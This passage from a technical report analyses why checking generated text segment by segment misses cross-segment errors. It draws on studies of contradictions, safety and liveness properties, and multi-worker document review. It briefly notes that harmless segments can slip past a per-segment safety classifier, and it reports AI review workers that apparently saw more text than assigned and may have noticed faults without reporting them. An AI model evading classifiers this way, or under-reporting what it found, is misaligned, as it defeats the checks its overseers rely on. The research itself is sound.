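| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's two scores are 16 points apart because about one claim in six was true of somebody, but not of the person the paragraph seemed to describe. The two scores also rank the models differently. Llama beats Tulu when claims are counted separately, because it copies sentences from the passages more closely, but Tulu is better at not mixing people up. ChatGPT did best mainly by writing a separate biography for each person. Model size made little difference on an automatic version of the score, where a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 86.4% on all 500 names and the smaller one reached 86.0%.

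All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and every name was deliberately ambiguous, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often current models merge people in ordinary text. They do show that a paragraph can have a high share of supported claims and still describe no real person.

Shared names are not the only cause of such errors. Chiang and Lee also mention a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the sentence contains a local error, since it states a false link between them. Without the "because", a checker has no false statement to find. The same is true in the example of the heaters and the fires, where readers make the connection themselves.

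### True events in the wrong order

The order of true statements can also mislead. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Amy leaves her violent partner, Mike, and later goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing before the violence, the outing seems to have provoked it, and part of the blame shifts to Amy.

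Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie, a test set of such summaries. They started from 1,303 correct summaries of television episodes and books. These summaries were about 260 words long on average, and their source texts were about 4,200 words. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled the events. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, and was told that each event happened after the text so far.

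The program controlled how thoroughly it shuffled the events, measured by the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Ten events make 45 pairs. The easiest level reversed 36 to 40 of them, while the hardest reversed only three to six, which left most of the story intact. People who examined 200 of the shuffled summaries found that at least 96% at every level differed in meaning from the original, and that at least 98% kept the events unchanged.

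A checker should score the correct summary higher than the shuffled one. Zheng and colleagues measured this by AUROC, where guessing gives 50%. When GPT-4o mini judged each summary as a whole, it averaged 64.2%, ranging from 68.8% at the easiest level to 58.6% at the hardest. When the same model checked the claims one by one under FActScore, it reached 50.5%, so splitting the summary into claims removed practically all the information the model could have used to tell the two summaries apart. Adding an explicit comparison of the order of events raised claim-by-claim checking to 65.3%.

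The instruction to place each event after the last may have led the model to occasionally write a false "the next day", which would be a local error. FActScore's result suggests that such errors were rare, or that splitting the summary into claims removed the time words.

A text can present events out of order and still be correct, as long as the reader can work out what happened first. Zheng and colleagues also had the correct summaries rewritten with flashbacks and other devices, which changed the order of events on the page but not the meaning. These summaries still count as correct.

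### The premise that fails

It is tempting to argue that a document must be correct if the verifier approved all of it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The verifier passed every segment.
2. A segment that the verifier passes contains no error.
3. The document consists of these segments and nothing else.
4. If no segment contains an error, the document contains no error.

The loop makes the first and third premises true by construction. The second is false for real verifiers, as the 40-segment document showed, but a better verifier brings it closer to true. The fourth is false even if the verifier judges every segment correctly, so improving the verifier's accuracy or adding more votes per segment does not make it true.

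The fourth premise holds for requirements that apply to each segment separately. For example, if no sentence gives a birth date that differs from the patient's record, neither does the document. The premise fails for requirements about totals, agreement, order or completeness. He et al. explain that if an inconsistent set of claims is divided into two parts, the conflict may lie in the first part, in the second, or across the division. Checking the parts separately can rule out the first two possibilities but not the third. *SoK* looked for a condition under which splitting a claim into smaller ones preserves its truth, and found none in the literature it covers.

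Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, counted how often a response fails as a whole even though each of its steps is supported. Three models answered questions that require combining facts from several passages, and wrote out their reasoning in steps. Annotators labeled the 2,598 responses. In about 2,060, the evidence and the earlier steps supported every step, but 145 of these (7%) still failed. In 51 the reasoning pursued a different question from the one asked, in 25 it stopped short of the answer, and in 69 it established the right answer but the model gave a different one.

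One question was whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* had the director who was born first. The model correctly found that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960. It then concluded that the first was older and answered *Please Give*.

This is good evidence that supported steps don't guarantee a sound response. It is weaker evidence about cross-segment errors in the strict sense, such as inconsistent clauses in a lease, which can't be found by checking each clause alone. *Please Give* is the wrong answer, and a checker with the question and the passages could reject it without reading the steps. The final answer was wrong in 132 of the 145 cases, so checking the answer as its own segment could in principle catch most of them.

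### When the error becomes visible

A verifier that reads the whole prefix rather than only the newest segment can do much better, though the improvement depends on the kind of error.

A contradiction, a wrong total or a term used in two senses normally becomes visible only when the last segment involved arrives, because until then the segments could still belong to an acceptable document. The verifier therefore always objects to the newest segment, even when an older one is wrong. If the parties to the lease agreed that the tenant could leave at any time, the later clause is wrong and redrawing it solves the problem. If they agreed on a fixed term, the earlier clause is wrong, but the loop will keep rejecting the correct later one.

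Other errors are not final until the text ends. Omissions are the clearest case, since a later segment could still mention the blood test. The two prescriptions can be another. Suppose a later section of the summary tells the patient not to take the tablets on days when they take the cold remedy. If the requirement is that the prescribed doses never add up to more than 4 g a day, the summary broke it when the second prescription appeared, and the warning comes too late. If the requirement is that a patient who follows the whole summary never takes more than 4 g a day, the summary meets it because of the warning. Under this second requirement, the error consists of the two prescriptions and a missing warning, so it is complete only when the summary ends. Most false impressions are also not final until the end, since one more sentence, such as "The fires had nothing to do with the heaters",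 can usually correct them.

A third group of errors cannot be detected from the text alone, even if the verifier waits until the text is complete. The biography of Dick Hanley and the story in which Amy goes out with John first both read well, and only comparison with the sources reveals what is wrong. The benchmark in *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) consists of news previews that mislead by omission, so each preview is judged against the full article. *RCMN* (2026) examined how much models can tell about misleading public messages from the claim and its immediate context. The models could often infer a message's purpose and how readers would understand it, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on missing information or on evidence outside the message.

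Segments that are harmless on their own can also be harmful together, so a safety classifier that scores each segment separately may pass them all.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists faced the question of timing long before language models, when they wanted to monitor running programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of requirement, safety and liveness. "Safety" is a technical term here, unrelated to harm.

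A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Once a run of the program violates it, no continuation can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, and any unfinished run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. For a document with no maximum length, "the prescribed doses never exceed 4 g a day" is a safety property, and "the summary mentions the blood test" is a liveness property.

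The two differ in what a monitor can determine before the text ends. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and undecided. For the dose limit, the verdict can change from undecided to false, but it cannot become true while more text may follow. For the blood test, the verdict is undecided until the first mention, which makes it permanently true. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) describes the same asymmetry between "f never occurs", which a finite run can only refute, and "eventually s is reached", which it can only confirm.

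A verifier that answers only yes or no has to report undecided cases as one or the other. Reporting them as no would reject the first segment of every document, so it has to report them as yes. A yes on an unfinished text therefore often means only that the case is undecided.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every requirement combines one safety property and one liveness property. Their short proof uses the completable prefix, an idea from earlier in this report. Take any requirement P.

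- The safety part is that every prefix of the text can still be completed so that it meets P.
- The liveness part is that the text meets P or has a prefix that can no longer be completed.

A text that satisfies both parts must meet P, because the first part rules out the second part's other alternative, that some prefix cannot be completed. The second part is a liveness property because any prefix can be extended to satisfy it. If the prefix can be completed to meet P, that completion satisfies the first alternative, and if it cannot, the second alternative is already true. So a perfect verifier that tests whether each prefix can be completed enforces exactly the safety part of a requirement, and no check on a prefix will enforce the liveness part.

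Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a security monitor that watches a program step by step, and can only stop it, can enforce only safety properties. Schneider adds that replacing a forbidden step with a permitted one, instead of stopping the program, makes no material difference. Resampling a rejected segment is a replacement of this kind, so the basic loop has the same limit.

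Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may be denied the use of a resource forever. No monitor can catch a violation, because access might still come later. If the rule instead sets a maximum waiting time, it becomes a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation when the time is up.

A maximum length does the same for documents. If a summary must mention the blood test and may have no more than ten segments, leaving the test out of all ten is an error that no later segment can fix. A maximum length turns every requirement into a safety property in this way, because an unacceptable text of full length cannot be continued. The gain is limited, however, because the violation in this example still becomes certain only in the tenth segment.

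An earlier deadline helps more. If the follow-up section must mention the blood test, omitting it becomes a local error, which a verifier can find by reading that section alone. But the verifier will then reject a good summary that mentions the test elsewhere. Schneider likewise notes that enforcing a stricter security rule also enforces the original one, but may forbid harmless actions.

The limit applies only to monitors that let each step take effect at once. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can hold steps back and insert steps of their own. They proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable requirement in a class that includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. If nobody sees the hospital summary before it is finished, the software can hold back all ten segments, add a sentence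 about the blood test, and then release the text. A chatbot that shows its answer as it writes can't hold segments back in this way.

### The dependency kernel

The distinction between safety and liveness is about requirements. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, approaches the problem from the text itself and asks how strongly its parts depend on one another. For a target text of L tokens, written in response to an input X, the dependency kernel is a table with one entry for each pair of positions t and t′:

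K(t, t′) = I(y_t ; y_t′ | all other tokens, X).

Here y_t is the token at position t, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. Because the formula conditions on all the other tokens, it excludes any dependence between two tokens that exists only through a third.

Majumdar calls a kernel banded if its entries beyond a certain distance are zero, so that tokens depend directly only on their neighbors. Computer code is supposed to be roughly banded. In a dense kernel, dependence extends across the whole text, as in a poem with rhymes and recurring images. According to the paper, errors in a banded text stay local, while one early error in a dense text can damage everything after it.

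The mathematics does not fully support this contrast. Majumdar shows that the probability of an acceptable text is at most γ(L) × e^(−εL), where ε is the smallest chance of a new error at each token and γ(L), which is never more than 1, accounts for the effect of earlier errors. Majumdar proves that γ(L) falls at least exponentially with length for dense kernels and at most exponentially for banded kernels. But Majumdar also notes that earlier errors can add at most 1 per token to the exponent, which means that γ(L) is at least e^(−L/2) for every kernel, including dense ones. The result for banded kernels therefore holds for all texts and does not show that banded texts do any better.

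The kernel can also miss dependencies that matter for checking. Suppose a letter names a medicine in three places, and all three must agree. The third mention already determines the first, so the second adds no information about it. The entry for the first and second mentions is therefore zero, and so are the entries for the other two pairs. The kernel shows no dependence among the three mentions, although changing any one of them creates a contradiction.

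The evidence from real text is also limited. Majumdar plots the dependence between positions for five collections of code, mathematics, news and stories, but only across 32 tokens, which is a sentence or two. The plots also use plain mutual information, without conditioning on the other tokens, so they do not show the kernel itself.

From this framework, Majumdar concludes that checking during generation works for code but not for texts with dense kernels. He argues that the quality of such a text depends on tokens not yet generated, which makes it "a global property that no prefix-based oracle can assess". An oracle here is a verifier that reads the input and the text up to position t and corrects any error it finds.

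Some errors that span several segments can be detected before the text is finished, depending on the property and the position. A contradiction between the first page and the fortieth is a dependency over a very long distance, but an oracle can detect it on page forty without seeing page forty-one. A rhyme can be checked as soon as the second line ends. The kernel does not distinguish these cases from an omission, because it records how strongly two positions depend on each other, not when a reader could notice an error.

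When t equals L, the prefix is the whole text, so the oracle can assess any property that the text and the input determine, including rhyme scheme, total dose and completeness. The claim therefore holds only for unfinished text, and only for properties that the remaining tokens could still change. A check at the last position saves the generator no work, but it can still stop the document from going out.

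## What goes undetected when no checker sees the whole document

A final check can find a cross-segment error only if some reader sees all the passages involved. Software that reviews long documents often has no such reader, because it divides the text among several copies of a language model, called workers, and merges their findings into one report. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, measured how many contradictions this leaves unreported.

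### One reader against five

The test used four documents: an investment fund prospectus, a software license with a joint development agreement, and technical specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud service. Fukui planted four contradictions in each, always between two distant sections that are acceptable separately. These are the four in the license agreement:

| One section | Another section |
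|---|---|
| Indemnities have a cap of 200%. | Indemnities for data breaches have no cap. |
| The parties must disclose claims in full. | The parties must keep silent for five years or pay a 300% penalty. |
| All disputes go to arbitration in Singapore. | Only the Tokyo District Court may decide disputes about termination. |
| Each party may sell products based on jointly owned work independently. | Joint work requires written consent. |

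Contracts often set a general rule and then list exceptions, so a lawyer might not call the first pair a contradiction unless the cap is worded to apply without exception.

Ten model configurations reviewed the documents in two ways. In one, a single copy of the model received the whole document. In the other, five workers each reviewed their own sections without being told about the others, and the software merged their reviews. In an eight-section document, for example, the workers had sections 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6 and 7–8. Each model did about 40 reviews per condition, which gave 160 chances to report a planted contradiction. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the answer key and judged whether each report identified the conflict between the two sections, and discussing only one of them did not count.

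| Model | Missed by one reader | Missed by five workers | False alarms by five workers, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.4% | 97.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.8% | 94.4% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.5% | 86.2% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extended reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100% | 0 |
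| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 100% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 100% | 0 |

Nine of the ten models missed 21% to 38% of the contradictions when they read the whole document alone, and 74% to 100% when five workers each read part of it. The tenth, Llama, found almost nothing even with the whole text, so dividing it made little difference. Extended reasoning helped Opus 4.7, but its workers still found only 26% of the contradictions, compared with 77% when it read alone.

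### Sensitivity and readiness to report

A reviewer can find more errors just by reporting more, so Fukui also had the workers review versions of the documents without the planted contradictions, 24 times per model. The last column of the table counts how often a report described a contradiction that wasn't there. Each of these reviews could add up to four to the count, one for each entry in the answer key, so an invented conflict that matched no entry probably didn't count.

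Signal detection theory separates how well a reviewer distinguishes faulty from clean documents, the sensitivity d′, from how reluctant the reviewer is to report anything, the criterion c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of planted contradictions that the reviewer reports, F is the share of cases without a contradiction in which the reviewer reports one anyway, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the reviewer reports a contradiction equally often whether or not there is one.

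Sonnet 4.5's workers reported 9 of 160 planted contradictions and raised one false alarm in 96 chances. After a small correction for rare events, this gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.59 and a response criterion (c) of 1.86. Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning reported 42 contradictions and raised nine false alarms, for a d′ of 0.66 and a c of 0.96. It found almost five times as many contradictions with nearly the same sensitivity, mainly because its threshold for reporting was lower. Lowering a verifier's threshold for rejecting text would similarly make it reject more text that contains errors, but also more text that doesn't.

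These values are rough because there were so few false alarms. Gemini's d′ of 0.55 is based on three correct reports and no false alarms, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fukui attributes the greater readiness of newer Claude models to stronger alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. But successive models differ in many other ways, and two of the five Claude entries are the same model with and without extended reasoning.

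### The mislabeled assignments

Before publication, Fukui discovered a mistake in the workers' instructions. The software still used section labels from an earlier experiment with a different document, so the assignments did not match the four documents under review. The workers might have missed the contradictions because their instructions made no sense.

Fukui corrected the labels for the prospectus and the clinical specification, assigned the two halves of each contradiction to different workers, and specified in advance how to interpret the result. With Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, a single reader found 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%), while five workers found 12 (15.0%). The workers' detection rate was 83% lower than the single reader's, compared with 82% lower with the wrong labels.

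The wrong labels therefore don't explain the drop, at least for this model and these two documents. Some doubt remains about whether the corrected division separated every contradiction. The workers found 5% of the contradictions in the prospectus but 25% in the clinical specification. Fukui suggests that one worker may have received both halves of some contradictions in the specification, but also states that a check before the rerun had confirmed that all eight were separated.

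### What the experiment supports

By definition, a worker who sees only one half of a cross-segment error cannot establish the conflict. In the experiment, merging the reviews rarely made up for this, likely because reviewers write about problems. A worker who finds an arbitration clause acceptable has no reason to mention it, so whoever merges the reviews never learns that it conflicts with a clause elsewhere.

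The size of the drop may have other causes too. In the transcripts Fukui quotes, the workers discuss their group and an absent colleague called Emma. One worker's private notes compare sections 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11 of the contract, which is more than any worker should have known about. The workers seem to have exchanged information or seen more of the text than they were meant to, and the conversation may have distracted them. Fukui argues that the worker who wrote those notes noticed the faults but did not care enough to report them. But the worker complains in the notes that all the terms favor the same party, which is a different fault from two clauses that contradict each other.

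An earlier experiment by the same author provides some evidence that distraction was not the main cause. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), teams of five copies of Sonnet 4.5, each playing a character, reviewed a specification containing three errors, each within a single section. One paragraph, for instance, required the software to process data instantly and also to process it once a day. The teams found each error in at least 98% of 125 reviews, so working in a group did not stop this model from finding errors in one place. However, the scoring was a crude keyword search that also got hits in all 60 reviews of clean specifications. A better control would give all five workers the whole document under otherwise identical instructions.

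The percentages have other limits. The 160 chances per model came from only 16 contradictions in four documents, so they are far from independent. The scoring model read only the first 8,000 characters of each report and counted any contradiction reported after that as missed. If merged reports were longer than single ones, this made the workers look worse. The scoring model could also make mistakes, although matching a report against an answer key is easier than finding a contradiction. All ten models are now at least a generation old.

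Fukui tested reviews of finished documents, so applying the result to segment-by-segment generation is an inference. A verifier that reads only the newest segment cannot see the rest of the document, just like a worker given one section. Its position may be worse, because a yes or no conveys less information than a written review.

The percentages themselves do not apply to generated text. Fukui planted every contradiction, whereas a generator that has the earlier text in its input can avoid many contradictions while writing. A verifier may also receive all the earlier text. If so, by the last segment it sees much the same as Fukui's single readers did, so the more relevant figure is the 21% to 38% of contradictions that nine models missed with the whole document in their input.

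### Passing information between readers

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, provide a way to locate the loss. They write the share of a perfect score that a divided system keeps as a product of three factors:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

The first factor is the best score anyone could reach from perfect worker notes. The second is how well the merging model uses such notes, and the third accounts for the workers' mistakes. Contradictions between sections reduce the first factor, and more capable workers can't raise it if they still report the same kind of information.

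Changing what the workers report can let the merging model detect more. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. The merging model can always find it if each worker returns the two smallest numbers in its part, but may not if each returns only the second-smallest. Similarly, the merging model can add up the doses in the two paracetamol prescriptions if each worker reports the amount, such as "4 g of paracetamol a day", rather than just "dose acceptable".

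Dividing a text also helps, because a single reader makes more mistakes as the text gets longer. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o and other older models, weaker models that each read part of a very long text often beat a stronger one that read it all at once, except when the task depended heavily on links between the parts.

Letting the workers communicate is not enough. *Silo-Bench* (2026) split the information needed for a task among agents (models that act over many steps). Across 1,620 experiments, the agents actively exchanged information but often failed to combine it.

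Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a newer model in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*. They planted 20 contradictions in the documentation of each of 16 software projects. In the harder version, each project had 320 passages of about 1,000 tokens, 280 of them irrelevant. One agent using Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6% of the contradictions, while eight agents that could publish notes and search one another's found 57.5%.

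These results are compatible with Fukui's, because every agent could open any passage. The lone agent did not read them all. It used the search and reading tools about 131 times on average, too few to open the 320 passages one by one. Part of the gain from eight agents therefore comes from covering more of the text. The scoring also favors agents that report a lot, since false reports are not penalized and a report counts if it includes the altered passage, even when it pairs that passage with the wrong one.

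Comparing every pair of sections would catch contradictions like Fukui's, which each involve two sections. *Global Coherence* (2026) shows when this fails for larger groups. Suppose three teams must each use one of two rooms at the same hour, and no two teams may share. Any two teams can find an arrangement, but all three cannot. Reviewers who compare the rooms each team could use will therefore pass every pair, though they would find the conflict if they compared the rooms the teams have actually booked. Pairwise checks of what is possible are guaranteed to be enough only when the links between the parts contain no loops. In a contract, a stated price is like a booking, but clauses that leave a party several options can conflict as a group even when every pair passes.

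### Contradictions that nobody planted

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, looked for contradictions that models produce without prompting. They used 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts gave only a premise, while others gave an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an end to connect. An automated checker based on the model o4-mini then searched each story:

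1. It extracted passages that might conflict, with separate instructions for timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and style.
2. It compared the passages in pairs and labeled each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it recorded the two quotations, their positions, the reason they conflict, and one of 19 error types.
4. It put the results into a standard report.

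In one story, for example, a character has blue eyes in paragraph 6 and emerald eyes in paragraph 17. These are some of the rates:

| Model | Average words per story | Contradictions found per story | Contradictions found per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
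| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of contradictions per story, but GPT-5 wrote about seven times as much. Across models, contradictions were most common in factual details and timelines, and stories written from only a premise usually had higher contradiction rates than the others.

The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to story length, though the correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.97) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). The number of pairs of passages grows with the square of the length, so either most pairs share no details that could conflict or the checker misses more contradictions in longer stories. However, *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models had a lower rate of contradictions at 12,000 words than at 3,000, and *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*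 (2026) warns that a model judging 50,000 words or more at once cannot list every contradiction.

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 550 of them and made 72 other reports. Two professional novelists found at most 17%, but they finished all 200 stories in two days, so their result is weak evidence of what a careful human editor would find.

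The 72 other reports matter more for interpreting the table. They come to 0.36 per story, four times the rate at which the checker reported contradictions in GPT-5's stories. Some of the 72 may be real errors that nobody planted, but the test does not establish how many of the rare contradictions reported in the best models' stories are real.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) shows how much consistency depends on which earlier facts the generator receives. GPT-5 wrote stories in segments, and different memory systems chose those facts. It produced 0.19 contradictions per 10,000 words with the best system and 1.13 with one of the weaker ones.

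Error rates from different studies are hard to compare. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its story-writing system had error rates in the low single digits per 10,000 words, higher than most of those in the table. So newer models have not clearly eliminated the problem, though the difference may come from how the studies set up the writing and checking.

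### How far apart the two passages are

A verifier with a short window, such as the newest segment and the 1,000 words before it, can catch a contradiction only if both conflicting passages fall inside the window. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the first statement of a fact and the passage that contradicts it, as a share of the story's length. The last column converts their average distances into word counts for a 9,000-word story.

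| Type of contradiction | Average distance | In a 9,000-word story |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 31.0% | 2,800 words |
| Dates and times | 29.7% | 2,700 words |
| Characters' memories | 25.4% | 2,300 words |
| Numbers and quantities | 23.8% | 2,100 words |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.4% | 2,100 words |
| Names | 23.3% | 2,100 words |
| Narrative perspective | 4.7% | 400 words |

In a story of this length, a check with a 1,000-word window would catch most slips in narrative perspective, such as a change from "she" to "I" within a scene. The conflicting passages are about 400 words apart on average, so fewer than half of these slips can span more than 1,000 words. For the other six types of error, the average distance is at least twice the window. The check would still catch some of these errors, such as a name that changes within a page, because an average of 2,100 words can include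 much shorter distances, but it would not be reliable for any of the six types.

The average distance between contradictory passages varies by model. For contradictions about dates, it was 33% of the story's length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 made so few errors that its averages are unreliable. The true averages may be higher than those in the table, because the checker missed 45% of the planted errors and passages that are far apart are probably harder to match.

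Fiction is only a rough guide to other documents. A checker with a short window would catch the paragraph that requires both instant and daily processing, wherever it appears, but would miss Fukui's contract clauses, which are deliberately far apart.

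## Methods for checking across segments and repairing what they find

The simplest way to let a verifier compare distant passages is to give it the whole prefix at every check.

### Rereading the whole prefix

A verifier that rereads the whole text after each new segment reads one segment at the first check, two at the second, and so on. For a 40-segment document, this adds up to 820 segment readings, compared with 40 for a verifier that reads only the newest segment.

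Checking costs much less if the software keeps the verifier's earlier computation, because each new input repeats the previous one and adds a segment at the end. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, the model's provider charged about a thirtieth of the normal price for input it had already processed. At that rate, the 780 repeated readings cost about as much as 25 new ones, so the total cost is that of about 65 new readings instead of 820. The saving applies only up to the first changed word, so after an edit to an early segment, the verifier has to process everything that follows again.

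The same paper tested whether a model can still find a contradiction when the two conflicting statements are far apart. The researchers inserted pairs of contradictory statements into stories their own system had written. The later statement was always in roughly the last 10,000 words. The earlier one was just before that stretch, halfway back to the beginning, or in the opening chapter, so the two were up to about 101,000 words apart. The checker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to report anything in the last stretch that conflicted with anything before it. It reported 119 of 120 planted contradictions under the right category, and neither the length of the story nor the distance between the statements predicted detection.

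This depends on the model. In an earlier trial, a weaker checker found 93% of the contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. When the researchers inserted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly reported six of the pairs as contradictions of the type being tested.

Natural contradictions are probably harder to find than these planted ones. The planted statements were explicit and made sense without the surrounding text. Each pair also contained a marker that appeared nowhere else in the story. The researchers used it to recognise the pair in the checker's report, but it may also have helped the checker connect the two statements. The inserted text was conspicuous, since the checker reported 79% of the consistent pairs as some kind of error, usually a shift in style. The two paracetamol prescriptions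 have none of these features. The second may give only a brand name, and the 4 g limit appears nowhere in the summary. The test therefore shows that distance alone need not prevent a good model from finding a contradiction, but a 99% detection rate is too much to expect on ordinary text. Most of the models in Fukui's experiment missed 21% to 38% of the planted contradictions in much shorter documents.

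The scope of the question also matters. When the researchers asked a model for every contradiction in a complete story, it reported an average of 3.7 at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000, only two and a half times as many for five times the text. They concluded that the model could not list them all, and limited later checks to the last part of each story. Segment-by-segment checking is already limited in this way, because the verifier only checks whether the newest segment conflicts with anything before it.

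### Keeping a record of commitments

A commitment record is a running list of the facts, figures, definitions and promises in a document. It is shorter than the document, so a model can read all of it before each new segment.

The story-writing system in the same paper, NSTAgent, works this way. It first writes an outline, which stays fixed, and then writes one chapter at a time. For each chapter the model receives the outline and the record but none of the earlier chapters, although it can search them or open a few. After finishing the chapter it updates three lists:

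- **Characters.** Each has one entry with their current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. A new entry replaces the old one.
- **Past events.** These are events that the outline does not mention and that may matter later. The model adds to this list but never shortens it.
- **Open promises.** These are things the story still owes the reader, such as the answer to a mystery. The model removes each one when a chapter delivers it.

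For a discharge summary, the third list could hold "mention the blood test" until a segment mentions it. This makes an omission visible while there is still time to fix it, which a check for contradictions cannot do.

The main comparison system used the same outline but kept its notes as a free-text summary, which the model rewrote after every chapter. The table shows how many contradictions the checker reported per 10,000 words with each of two models as the writer.

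| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The record helped most in the longest stories. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 100,000-word story cost about the same with the record ($1.32) as with the summary ($1.39). The checker tended to report one contradiction under several headings, so the differences between columns are more trustworthy than the numbers.

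Summaries lose exact details. One story was about a videotape that harms only people born after 1990, so birth dates were essential to the plot. In chapter 13, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961. By chapter 36 the summary gave "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gave her birth date as 6 February 1963. The year changed because the model kept rewriting the whole summary, which was more than 4,000 words long by then and had room for the right year. In the same way, a summary could shorten "paracetamol 1 g four times a day" to "regular paracetamol for pain", and then nobody could add up the doses.

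A record has the opposite weakness, because it preserves mistakes along with facts. In one story, the system called a character Bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The model entered the new name in the record, and later chapters used it. The system does not compare new entries with the earlier text, and the model used its tool for correcting earlier chapters at most 2.3 times per story on average.

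Access to the earlier text is still useful when there is a record. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the contradiction rate rose from 8.4 to 9.4 when the researchers removed the record, and to 9.8 when they removed the tools for searching, reading and correcting earlier chapters.

### Checking the record with a logic program

NSTAgent uses its record to write, so its results are about preventing contradictions. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, used a record to detect them. They gave models 390 case files, such as schedules or sets of access rules, and asked five to eight related questions about each.

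1. The model answers a question by saying that the case file proves a statement, that it refutes it, or that it leaves the matter open.
2. The model translates the answer into a logical formula and adds it to the record.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true, checks the record together with the facts of the case.
4. If they cannot all be true, the solver returns a group of formulas that conflict. The model then tries to revise its newest answer, and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails.

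The method raised the share of case files whose answers could all be true together from 56% to 94%. The share of individual answers that were correct hardly changed.

A solver handles conflicts among three or more commitments as well as it handles conflicts between two. If the record of the discharge summary contained 4 g and 2 g of paracetamol a day and a rule that the total may not exceed 4 g, the solver would report the conflict every time. But a language model writes the formulas, and if it enters the cold remedy under its brand name without the ingredient, the formulas are consistent and the solver finds nothing wrong. Many promises in ordinary prose, such as "the parties will act reasonably", are also hard to turn into useful formulas.

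### Comparing claims in pairs

Another approach is to split the document into claims and ask a model whether each pair can be true together. If each of 40 segments makes five claims, there are 200 claims and 19,900 pairs. The loop can spread the comparisons across segments, but the last segment alone takes 985. If the model wrongly reports one consistent pair in a thousand, a document with no contradictions still produces about 20 false reports.

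Comparing only claims about the same subject eliminates most of the comparisons. If the 200 claims fall into 20 subjects of ten claims each, 900 pairs remain. However, this method misses conflicts between claims that seem unrelated, such as one about painkillers and one about a cold.

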